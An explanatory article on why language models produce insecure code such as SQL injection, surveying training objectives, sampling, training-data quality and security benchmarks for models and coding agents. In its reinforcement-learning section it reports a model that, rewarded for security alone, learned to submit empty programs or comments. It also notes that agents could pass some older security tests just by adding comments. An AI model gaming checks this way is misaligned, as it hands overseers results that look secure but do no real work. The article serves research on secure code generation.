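# Why language models reproduce insecure code, and whether pattern matching can amount to secure reasoning

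## What does it mean for a language model to write insecure code?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Large language models can now write software when a developer describes a function in English or leaves a gap in a file. The code often works, but it can also contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner did not intend. Many of these flaws are well-known types that the same models can often describe correctly when asked. Researchers disagree about why models write insecure code, and about whether it reflects a permanent limit of such models or only the way developers have trained them so far.

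### How a model learns to write code

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or symbols such as a bracket) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers update each list with information from the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could follow. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical coding model from the software company JetBrains. It has 28 layers and gives a probability for each of 98,304 possible tokens at each step.

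The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers feed the network real text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, training pushes up this sum:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one token given everything before it, and a value closer to zero means a more likely token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective, averaged over all the training text. For Mellum 2, that text was about 10.6 trillion tokens. Code made up 23 percent of it at first and 59 percent by the last phase. The code included source files from public repositories, which the model was trained on three times.

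Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. For the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly, this stage used about 47 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the pretraining volume. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the stage adds little raw capability and mostly brings out what the model already has in the right form.

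The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can run it and check the result. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, describes a version that rewards code only if it passes every test. Kojic and colleagues instead reward the fraction of tests passed on a collection of realistic tasks, a few of which involve hardening code against attack. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes, so it cannot strengthen one that never appears.

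### One lookup, written two ways

Suppose a developer wants a function that finds a customer's balance by name. The records sit in a database, and the program has to query it in SQL, the usual language for the purpose. Here are two ways to do it:

```
# Version A: joined string
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)

# Version B: parameterised query
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"
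db.execute(query, [name])
```

Version A pastes the name into the text of the command. Version B puts a question mark there instead and sends the name to the database separately.

Both versions return Smith's row when given the name Smith, but only version A fails on O'Reilly. The apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the leftover letters are not valid SQL. The example comes from *CWE-89*, an entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software flaw. MITRE uses it to show that filtering the input is a poor fix, because O'Reilly is a valid surname and a program that strips out the apostrophe records it incorrectly.

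An attacker can deliberately close the quotation, as the name O'Reilly does by accident, and then add a condition that is always true. The database then returns every row instead of one, because it treats part of the "name" as part of the command. Version B is immune to this. According to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, the database looks for a customer whose name matches the entire string. The flaw in version A is SQL injection, which is number 89 on the CWE list and very common. CIRCL's *CWE-89* page, part of a public vulnerability database in Luxembourg, lists 28,532 vulnerabilities under that number.

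Functional correctness means doing what the user asked on ordinary inputs. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) contrasts it with security correctness, which concerns whether properties such as confidentiality hold under adversarial conditions. A test suite that looks up Smith and Garcia will pass both the secure and the insecure version, and reinforcement learning that relied on those tests would reward both equally. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), 29.2 percent of the working programs from four freely downloadable models failed the security check.

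### Why security is a different kind of requirement

Functional tests and security properties differ partly in which inputs they cover. A functional test checks that the program gives the right output for each input on a finite list. A security property holds only if the program does not do the forbidden thing for any input an attacker could supply, so an attacker needs only one exception.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in 1975 that secure systems are hard to build because the requirement to prevent all unauthorised actions has a "negative quality" (excerpted for a university course in Levchenko (2017), *Principles*). Testing is of limited help with such a requirement. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) points out that a large program has too many possible executions to test them all, and that the exploitable ones tend to lie where normal use seldom goes, such as in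 error handling or in a race between two operations that needs precise timing. A search that finds no flaw may therefore have missed one.

Security also depends on code that may be far away. If the name in version A comes from a form on a website, it is tainted input, meaning that an outsider can control it and nothing has yet checked or neutralised it. If it comes from a short list inside the program, no outsider can change it and the joined string is harmless. OWASP gives the legitimate example of a database table name, which cannot be passed as a parameter, so a program may choose one from a fixed list and join it into the query. Telling the two cases apart requires following the data flow, the route a value takes from its entry into the program to its use, which can pass through many functions and files.

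Static analysis tools search a program's text for flaws without running it, and some, including one sold by the security company Veracode, trace data flow automatically. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), the tool often has to follow data through large parts of an application and model which functions call which and which variables refer to the same piece of memory. All such tools raise some false alarms and miss some real flaws.

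The database lookup is an easy example because version B is safe whether or not the name is tainted, so a programmer who always writes version B has nothing to trace. Some other flaws have no such shortcut. In cross-site scripting (CWE-80), an outsider's text ends up running as code in another visitor's browser, and according to Veracode, the hard part is working out which variables need cleaning. To avoid file path flaws (CWE-73), the code's author must also know which paths are legitimate in that application, and a general-purpose check cannot supply that knowledge.

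Code can also be insecure because a check is missing. Suppose version B sits behind a login page, but the function never checks that the requested name matches the logged-in customer's. Any customer can then read any other customer's balance, although no line looks wrong and every ordinary lookup works. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal such errors, because normal users do not try the improper routes. They also noted that a mechanism that grants access only on explicit permission tends to fail by refusing someone, who soon complains, whereas one that lists whom to keep out tends to fail by letting someone in, which can go unnoticed.

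Omissions are also hard to judge while a model is still writing. Livshits notes that a half-finished program that has not yet cleaned its input might do so later, so the code written so far does not show whether the finished program will be insecure. The missing code is often short. Most of the fixes in PatchDB, a collection of security patches that Livshits cites, are one or two lines long.

### What "pattern matching" and "reasoning" can mean

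Critics often blame insecure code on pattern matching, a term with at least three meanings. An argument that holds for one meaning may fail for another.

In the narrowest sense, a model writes insecure code by copying it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reports that a prominent definition of memorisation is the exact reproduction of training text. A model that copies might write version A because a tutorial in its training data contained that exact function.

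A model can also interpolate, filling in between examples it has seen. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally and reserves the term "pattern matching" for it. If two fragments of input, a and a′, appear in at least k shared contexts in the training data, and both give the same output in every one of those contexts, a learner can treat them as interchangeable. The paper defines the coverage of the data as all the inputs that such swaps can reach from a training example. A learner that relies on swaps alone has no basis for an answer outside that coverage. The definition is for short, fixed-length sequences of symbols with one right answer, so it applies only loosely to real programs. A rough equivalent would be a model that has seen many lookups of customers and of orders, and writes one for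 invoices by changing the nouns. Whether it writes version A or version B depends on the examples.

In the widest sense, pattern matching includes applying a general rule learned from examples. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses English verbs to show that a single network can learn the rule that produces "jumped" and also memorise exceptions such as "went". *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested models on patterns of randomly chosen tokens, which they could not have remembered from ordinary text. In one task, every Pythia model with more than 400 million parameters scored almost perfectly. The paper calls this ability pattern matching and concludes that it goes beyond memorisation. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching more narrowly, and class the use of a function's general properties, or the reuse of one operation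 in several places, as separate mechanisms. For the database lookup, the rule might be "never let outside data into the text of a command", which a model could in principle apply to a database library that did not exist when it was trained.

Calling a model's output "just pattern matching" is therefore a serious criticism if it means copying, and a fairly mild one if it means following a general rule. Critics usually mean that the model produces code because it resembles training examples, without working out what the code does, which is true of both copying and interpolation. Even in that sense, the label may fit one of a model's answers and not another. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the same model both memorised and generalised, and that its mechanisms for memorising were built on those for generalising.

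Secure reasoning is working out whether any input or action open to an attacker can break a stated security property. Under a behavioural standard, the model only has to reach the right verdict reliably, including on programs unlike those in its training data. Under a process standard, it must reach the verdict by following the data flow or doing something equivalent, not by relying on cues that happen to match the right answer. Veracode suspects that models rely on such cues when they do clean a variable, since variables with names like "username" are probably cleaned in many training examples.

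A model can meet one standard without the other. If it always writes version B, it will pass any test for SQL injection on lookups like this one, even though it may not have analysed anything. The same is true of a human programmer who writes version B out of habit. Chang and colleagues similarly object that behavioural studies often set tasks a learner could solve by several mechanisms, so success does not show which one it used. They therefore design their experiments to rule out the alternatives, and they also examine the representations inside the network.

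The dispute is about whether a system that learned by predicting text can reason about security. Skeptics hold that such a system learns what code usually looks like, and that this can never amount to analyzing every hostile input and every distant line of code. Veracode thinks language models are unlikely ever to trace tainted data directly, because doing so depends heavily on what the code means and would need an immense amount of context. The skeptics' opponents reply that next-token prediction is the training objective, which leaves open what a network computes to meet it. They cite evidence that models internally track what a program does, previously unknown flaws that AI systems have found, and machine-checked proofs of security properties. Both camps appeal to theorems about computation. Livshits does not fully side with either camp, and argues that AI tools increasingly find flaws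 that expert testers missed, but that probabilistic checkers still cannot make generated code secure. On this view, stronger guarantees require hard constraints on what a model may write.

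## How often do models write insecure code, and which flaws persist?

The first widely cited measurement came soon after GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs that Copilot could complete safely or unsafely, based on types of flaw that MITRE ranks as especially dangerous. Roughly 40 percent of the completions were vulnerable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of code written by autonomous agents, still cites that figure.

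Norbert Tihanyi and colleagues collected about 331,000 C programs written by several language models and checked them with a formal verification tool. At least 62 percent contained a vulnerability. The true share could be higher, because the tool checks a program's behaviour only up to a set number of steps and can miss flaws that appear later.

Both figures are now out of date, and neither is a general rate of insecure code. Pearce and colleagues picked situations where a flaw was likely. C programmers have to manage memory themselves, which can lead to errors that Python programs rarely have. Because the result depends so much on the tasks, the language and the method of detection, researchers can only see a trend by repeating the same test on new models.

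### Veracode's repeated test

Since July 2025, Veracode has tested models on 80 coding tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java) and four types of flaw. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography (CWE-327) and log injection (CWE-117). Weak cryptography includes encrypting data with a method that attackers know how to break. In log injection, an outsider forges an entry in the program's log by submitting text that contains a line break.

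For each task, Veracode removes part of a function and leaves a comment describing what the missing code should do. In one published example, the code should fetch all columns of a "users" table where the ID matches, which is nearly the same job as the balance lookup. The prompt does not mention security. Veracode compiles the model's answer if the language requires it, then runs its own static analysis tool on it. The answer passes if the tool does not find the flaw in question. The test does not check whether the code works, so a model could pass by leaving out the query. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found this was extremely rare.

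The average security pass rate was 55 percent in the first edition of the *GenAI Code Security Report* in July 2025. It was still 55 percent in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56 percent in the July 2026 edition of the *GenAI Code Security Report*. On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced a rise to 62 percent, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73 percent. The blogger Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, gives the October breakdown by flaw:

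| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 86% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12.0% | 13% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Headline average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

According to Veracode, the share of model answers that compile rose from about 50 percent in 2023 to more than 95 percent by spring 2026. Specialising in code did not help with security. In the July 2026 edition, coding models averaged 51 percent on security and general-purpose models 52 percent. Size made little difference either, with large models at 53 percent and small ones at 51.

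Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 70 percent and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 72 percent, while GPT-5-chat, the version without reasoning, scored 52 percent. Veracode suggests that the intermediate steps work like an internal code review, or that OpenAI may have trained these models on security problems, since OpenAI reports their results in hacking competitions. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. Reasoning does not seem to be enough, because the average gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models over the whole series is only about six points. Veracode also found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were no better, within the margin of error, than the older GPT-4.1.

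Models scored lowest in Java, averaging 30 percent in July 2026, against 57 to 63 percent in the other three languages. Half of the Java tasks involve SQL injection or weak cryptography, so a model that reliably avoided those two flaws would score at least 50 percent. Models must therefore often write insecure Java code even where a standard safe version exists.

### Do the gains stop where data flow begins?

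Veracode explains the split by saying that models can avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography by habit, but avoiding cross-site scripting and log injection requires tracking which variables are tainted. The July 2026 edition attributes the low scores on these two flaws to an architectural limitation that more training data will not fix, and predicts that the scores will stay low until models can follow data across files and functions. According to Vonk, Chris Wysopal of Veracode told TechTarget that even the recent gains on cross-site scripting do not yet prove that models can do this.

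The test is poorly suited to settling the matter. Each task is little more than one function, and the *GenAI Code Security Report* acknowledges that models "have no way of determining" which variables need cleaning. A human expert with the same fragment could not trace the data either, because the rest of the program does not exist. The score therefore mostly measures what a model does by default when the code doesn't show whether a value needs cleaning. It can clean every value just in case, which should pass, or leave the cleaning to another part of the program. Neither default is clearly right. If two parts of a program clean the same text, a visitor may see "&amp;amp;" instead of a plain ampersand.

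The scanner's assumptions also affect the results. It has to treat a value from outside the function as either tainted or safe, and if it treats the value as tainted, it will fail a function whose caller would have cleaned the value first. Veracode describes its tool as very accurate on these four flaws, and for that reason did not review the results manually. It also states that the tool is neither flow sensitive nor path sensitive, meaning that it does not fully account for the order in which statements run or for which branch of an "if" the program took. For example, if a function rejects any name containing a line break before writing the name to the log, no one can use a line break to forge a log entry, but a tool that ignores branches might still report a flaw. Safe code from models that use such a check, instead of rewriting the text, could therefore be counted as insecure. It is unclear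 how often this happens.

Vonk instead distinguishes the flaws by whether they have a standard fix. Cross-site scripting usually does, such as a function that inserts text into a page without interpreting it, and modern web frameworks often apply the fix automatically. Log injection has no equivalent safe function. If this is right, models could improve on cross-site scripting by learning newer coding habits, without analyzing data flow. This fits the October figures, in which models improved by almost three points on cross-site scripting but showed no change on log injection.

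However, the best models do better on cross-site scripting and log injection than the averages for those flaws suggest. In July 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 68 percent and all its answers compiled, so it passed about 54 of the 80 tasks. Only 40 tasks involve SQL injection or weak cryptography. Even with a perfect score on those, GPT-5.5 must have passed at least 14 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 35 percent. In the same edition, models averaged 15 percent on cross-site scripting and 12 percent on log injection. The same arithmetic gives at least 40 percent for GPT-5 in October 2025, assuming nearly all of its answers compiled, and at least 46 percent for the two leaders in October 2026, if Veracode kept the same balance of tasks. GPT-5-chat, however, could have earned nearly all of its 52 percent on SQL injection and weak cryptography.

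Some models therefore avoid the harder flaws several times as often as the averages suggest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an architectural limit keeps scores low. Their better results don't show that they trace data, because a single function gives them little to trace and they may just sanitize more values by default.

The averages are also inconsistent. Vonk checked the October figures and confirmed that the 18 models' scores average 62 percent, but found that the four flaw types average 50.4 percent and the four languages 52.9 percent. With equal numbers of tasks in each category, all three figures should be about the same. Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post.

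The July figures have the same problem. General-purpose models averaged 52 percent and coding models 51 percent, so the average for all models should lie between them, but the headline figure was 56 percent. A likely reason is that the breakdowns pool every model Veracode has tested since the series began, more than 100 of them, while the headline covers only the latest batch. The July charts do plot models going back to 2023.

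If that is the reason, the rows of the table would barely change even if new models had improved a lot. At the SQL injection and cryptography rates shown, the 18 October models would need to pass about 38 percent of the tasks on the other two flaws to average 62 percent, but the table implies 15 percent. The flat line for log injection is therefore weak evidence about current models. Scores by flaw for each model would resolve this.

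The series warrants caution for other reasons too. Veracode sells the scanner that does the grading, and according to Vonk, its October post concludes that a mid-priced model with that scanner beats a top model without a scanner. The list of models grew from 11 in July to 18 in October, so some of the six-point rise may come from strong newcomers. The October announcement also says 73 percent broke a "previous high of 68%", but Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a summary of the July results, puts the previous year's leader at 72 percent. Each of the test's 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so the new record may beat the old one by less than one task.

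### Tests that attack the running program

Other researchers run the generated code and try to break it. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) did this in *BaxBench* because static analysis tools make mistakes and support only certain languages and frameworks. They had models write complete web application backends, which run on a server and answer requests. The benchmark's 392 tasks pair each of 28 small applications, such as a calculator and a forum, with each of 14 frameworks for building them.

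A backend must first pass functional tests. Exploits written by security experts then attack it. Some only send requests, as an outsider would, while others search the application's files and database afterwards for problems such as unencrypted passwords. A successful exploit proves that the program is insecure, but the exploits can miss flaws, so the score is an upper limit on the share of secure programs.

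Vero and colleagues tested 11 models on writing backends in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working backends, at 60 percent. The smaller o3-mini had the highest share that both worked and withstood the test exploits, at 35 percent. For each model, around half of the working programs were exploitable. In less popular frameworks, o1 wrote fewer working programs, and a larger share of those were vulnerable.

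The calculator task shows how an insecure program can be easier to write than a safe one. A user sends an expression such as "2 + 3" and expects the result. Most languages can run text as code, so a single call can compute the answer. But the server will then also run any program a user sends instead of a sum. A safe version has to check the expression before evaluating it. Safe solutions were about 6 percent longer than exploitable ones across all tasks, and about 15 percent longer for the calculator.

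Vero and colleagues also tried adding security reminders to the prompt. A general instruction to follow good security practice considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models they examined, but made no significant difference to the others. Every model produced its highest share of working, secure programs when the reminder listed each possible flaw in the application and how to avoid it, although the number of working programs generally fell. Developers could rarely write such a reminder, because they would already need to know every flaw the application might have.

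In a few applications, including the forum, reminders changed the output from mostly insecure to almost entirely secure. Vero and colleagues conclude that in such cases the models can write the secure version but do not account for security unless asked. Scores measured without reminders, including every score in Veracode's series, therefore reflect both flaws the model could have avoided if reminded and flaws it could not.

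Newer models are much better at writing code that works. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study in which Ilya Kabanov gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. Their code worked on 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, compared with 44 to 61 percent for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

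### Agents with a whole project to read

Many developers now use coding agents, models that can open files, run commands and test their own work. The main objection to Veracode's tasks doesn't apply to agents, because they can read the rest of the program.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of this kind so far. The researchers removed the code around each of 150 vulnerabilities, most of them from public records of flaws in real projects, and had an agent write the missing code from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks of different sizes. In the smallest, the agent fills in one or more functions, about 155 lines on average. In the next it rewrites whole files, and in the largest it rebuilds a substantial part of the project, about 4,100 lines on average.

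The task descriptions don't mention security. In one task, a service runs a system command to mount a disk. The agent learns what the command must achieve but gets no guidance on how to launch it safely. Hidden tests then check that the program works and replay a known attack against it.

Many of the existing security tests that Wu and colleagues started from inspected the program's text, and an agent could sometimes pass them just by adding the right comment. To prevent agents from passing by accident or trickery, the team rewrote all the tests to check the program's behavior as it runs. They then pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, and kept a task only if the code still failed the security tests.

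Six agents completed 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. The agent running Claude Fable 5 did best on security, writing code that both worked and was secure in 25.1 percent of tasks, while the others did so in 16.4 to 24.7 percent. About two-thirds or more of each agent's working solutions failed the security tests. The agents could build and run the project, used their highest reasoning settings and had up to 500 turns, but taking more turns did not make the code more secure.

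These scores are far below Veracode's 62 percent, but the newer benchmark is stricter. Half of Veracode's tasks involve flaws with a standard safe alternative, and an answer passes if the scanner does not find one particular flaw. In the newer benchmark, the program also has to work and withstand every attack it is tested against, an average of about seven per task. When selecting public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues also favoured large projects and flaws whose fixes touched many lines and files. Human developers had usually let the same flaws through. The 25 percent therefore reflects hard cases, and the rate for everyday code could be considerably better.

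If agents failed mainly because they lost track of data over long stretches of code, as Veracode's explanation suggests, their code should have become less secure as the tasks grew. Larger tasks reduced the share of working programs but did not make the code less secure. Agents almost never avoided flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as a rule that customers may see only their own balances. An agent could track every value through such a program and still not know the rule.

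Agents that avoided a flaw in one version of a task often reproduced it in another. The best agent produced working, secure code at all three sizes for only 12 percent of the vulnerabilities. An agent that passes a quarter of all tasks would score 25 percent on this measure if it were perfectly consistent, and less than 2 percent if its results were independent. The actual figure lies between the two, and some of the consistency may only reflect that certain flaws are easier to avoid than others.

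*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks. GPT-5.4, running in an agent program called OpenCode, passed the functional tests on 93 percent of tasks and the security tests on 28.5 percent. To narrow the gap, the paper proposes a second process that attacks the agent's new code, confirms which attacks succeed and sends the details back for repair, for up to five rounds. This raised the security score in every reported configuration and mostly left the functional score intact. The attacker used the same model as the agent, so the model could find at least some of the flaws when instructed to look for them.

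Agents may also never see the existing code that is relevant to security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 145 tasks from 51 open-source projects, in which two experts marked this code for each task, such as a function elsewhere in the project that already cleans user input. Agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36 percent of their runs, because they searched mainly for what they needed to make the program work. If an agent never saw the safeguard, its failure doesn't show whether it would have understood the safeguard or used it correctly.

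## How does next-token training make insecure code likely?

Most of the tests above gave the model an ordinary request that did not mention security. A model's response to such a request depends on what its training made likely, and pretraining makes the model likely to write whatever was common in the training text.

### What pretraining aims for

Researchers usually write the goal of pretraining as a loss to minimise, the cross-entropy. It is the average of

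−log p(w | s)

over the training text, where s is a context, w is the token that came next, and p is the probability the model gave that token.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states the well-known result that the next-token training loss is lowest only when the model's probability for each next token equals that token's true frequency after the same context. The loss is the sum of a fixed amount that no model can remove and a measure of the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. That distance is zero only when the two match.

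As an invented example, suppose that 70 percent of the continuations of some prompt join strings, like version A of the balance lookup, and 30 percent use a parameterised query, like version B. If the model gives version A a probability of q, its average loss on this choice is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7, and rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9. If the network could tell that version A is dangerous and gave it a probability of only 10 percent, its loss would be 1.64, and further training would push the probability back up towards 70 percent.

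The formula has no term for security. Security can still affect the result, because the frequencies depend on context. If version B usually follows a comment about preventing SQL injection, the loss trains the model to write version B after such a comment.

Real models only approximate the ideal solution because, as Saunshi and colleagues note, the training data is finite, the training procedure is imperfect, and a network of a given size cannot represent every set of probabilities. Most prompts also never appear word for word in the training text, so the network must estimate the frequencies from similar contexts. We can therefore use the argument to predict which completions a model will tend to produce, but not their exact percentages.

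### How sampling can turn a majority into a rule

The program that runs the model still has to pick a token, and a setting called temperature affects the choice. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one.

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are, so the model in the example joins strings 70 percent of the time. At 0.5, the program squares them to get 0.49 and 0.09, which raises the share of joined strings to about 84 percent. At zero, the program always takes the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding, so every user who enters that prompt gets joined strings, even though only 70 percent of programmers wrote the code that way.

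A single token can determine which version of the lookup the model writes. Both versions begin with the same text, up to "WHERE name =", where version A continues with a quotation mark and version B with a question mark. Once the model has generated the quotation mark, the quotation mark is part of the context, and the rest of version A is the natural continuation.

A lower temperature favours the most likely continuation, whether or not it is secure. If only 30 percent of the continuations joined strings, a temperature of 0.5 would cut that to about 16 percent and greedy decoding would remove it. Across many prompts, increases and decreases in insecure code can cancel out. Greedy decoding can also choose insecure code when most continuations are safe, because the safe ones may be split between several forms. For example, some database libraries mark a parameter with "?" and others with "%s".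 If 40 percent of continuations joined strings and 30 percent used each of the safe forms, greedy decoding would join strings every time.

### Why insecure code is common in the training text

Code models learn from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Public code accumulates, so old coding practices stay in the training data long after programmers have adopted better ones.

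In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for outdated code in The Stack v2, an open collection of about 583 million code files that developers use to train models. They checked each file against a history of nearly all public projects. About 17 percent of the files had a newer version, and about 17 percent of those files had received what looked like a bug fix, judging by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmer's note on the change. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the collection came out in 2024.

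A cleaned version of the collection, with 87 million files, still contained 19,944 files (about 0.02 percent) with a publicly recorded vulnerability that a later version fixed. These are too few to make insecure code the norm on their own, but most insecure code never gets a public record because nobody examines it. In the full collection, 58 percent of the files had never changed since their creation, which Jahanshahi and Mockus take as a sign that few people used them. They acknowledge that they assumed, rather than tested, that flaws in the data cause flaws in the output. Experiments that filter or alter the data, covered in the next section, test this more directly.

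Other insecure code in the training data was written that way on purpose. OWASP, for example, publishes WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable web application for teaching security. Such projects usually carry a warning, which a model can learn to associate with the flaws, but someone may copy a single file without it. Tutorials often leave out checks to keep an example short, and readers paste the example into real programs.

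The wording of the request affects the security of the code too. A request for a function that finds a balance by name resembles the comments above many everyday functions, so the model's answer will reflect everyday code more than security guides. Consistent with this, Vero and colleagues found that, for some applications, a security reminder was enough to turn mostly insecure output into mostly secure output.

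The frequency argument does not require the model to have seen a particular flaw. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,899 single-statement bugs from Java projects, along with their fixes. The bugs were not specifically security flaws. The study checked whether the buggy and fixed versions appeared in The Stack v2, which supplied much of the training code for the models it examined. Neither version appeared in 67 percent of cases, only the fix appeared in 14 percent, and only the bug in 7 percent.

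Given the code leading up to the faulty statement, the models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix. Simply copying the version they had seen more often should have favored the fix. They reproduced the bug more often even when neither version was in the training data. The problem was worse when they had seen only the bug, and having seen only the fix helped little. The three sizes of StarCoder2, from 3 to 15 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

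The way the bugs were selected may explain much of this. Each one is a mistake that a programmer made, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that it then got past testing and perhaps code review. The code before it has therefore already led a person to write the bug, so a model that is good at predicting what people write should tend to repeat it. The result does not mean that models generally write more bugs than correct statements.

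### What later training changes and leaves alone

Instruction tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining, so it teaches the model the habits of whoever wrote the example answers. If those answers join strings, the model will learn to do so too.

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a score. Developers commonly maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives the ideal solution:

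π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to request x, r is the score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers get the same score, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Suppose a model answers a request with a working query built by joining strings 35 percent of the time, a working parameterised query 15 percent of the time, and broken code otherwise. Developers then reward it only for passing functional tests. If training eliminates the broken code, the other two answers rise to 70 and 30 percent. The model now produces working but insecure code twice as often, and the secure share of its working code is still 30 percent. Something like this could explain why, in the benchmarks, newer models write far more working code while security lags behind.

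*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the ideal solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. When a secure and an insecure program both pass every test, they share the highest score, so the score gives no reason to choose one over the other.

In practice, the outcome can be worse than the formula suggests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with functional tests as the only reward. On 85 database tasks, the share of its programs that passed the functional tests rose from 65 to 87 percent, while the share that passed a check for SQL injection fell from 88 to 6 percent. The number that passed both fell from 50 to 3. Two smaller models also wrote much less secure code on these tasks after training. On a broader set of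 164 tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's security score fell only from 39 to 35 percent.

Equal rewards should have left the balance between secure and insecure programs roughly unchanged. At the start, 50 of the 75 secure programs passed the functional tests, compared with 5 of the 10 insecure ones, so the tests did not obviously favour insecure code either. One possible explanation is that training settled on a single template that suited many of the tasks and happened to join strings.

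When Yao and colleagues rewarded both functional tests and the security check, the same model scored 86 percent on function and 100 percent on security. When they rewarded security alone in early experiments, the model learned to submit empty programs or comments, which contain no flaws.

The 100 percent figure also comes from the checker that supplied the reward. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* compared that kind of reward with one based on attacking the running program. Every model learned to score well on the reward it was trained with, but those trained with the attack-based reward did better on hidden tests of function and security. Reinforcement learning can therefore shift a model towards secure code, but only to the extent that the reward detects insecure code.

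Some developers base the score on human judgements instead of tests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who judge answers systematically favour familiar text. If this preference raises the score in proportion to an answer's log-probability, the formula above raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one, as a low temperature does. Where the insecure version is the familiar one, this would make it more dominant. The finding is about text in general, so applying it to insecure code is an inference.

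### Do models give vulnerable code a higher probability?

If pretraining makes insecure code likely, the effect should appear in the probabilities that models assign to code. In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues tested this on 2,516 pairs of real code covering 25 CWE types. Each pair contains the code before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. The researchers gave both versions to six open base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and reported a bias towards insecure code in about 92 percent of cases.

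One example comes from NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. The vulnerable version handles a certain kind of array before checking whether the number of dimensions is within the limit. The patch moves the check to the front. DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, assigned the vulnerable version a log-probability of −300.22 and the patched one −305.13. The difference of 4.91 means that the model assigned the vulnerable version about 136 (e^4.91) times the probability of the patched one.

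Length cannot explain this gap, because both versions are about 187 tokens long. That figure follows from the reported perplexities of 4.98 and 5.11, since perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. The two versions contain essentially the same lines in a different order. The model may have seen the old order more often, or the old order may resemble other code more closely.

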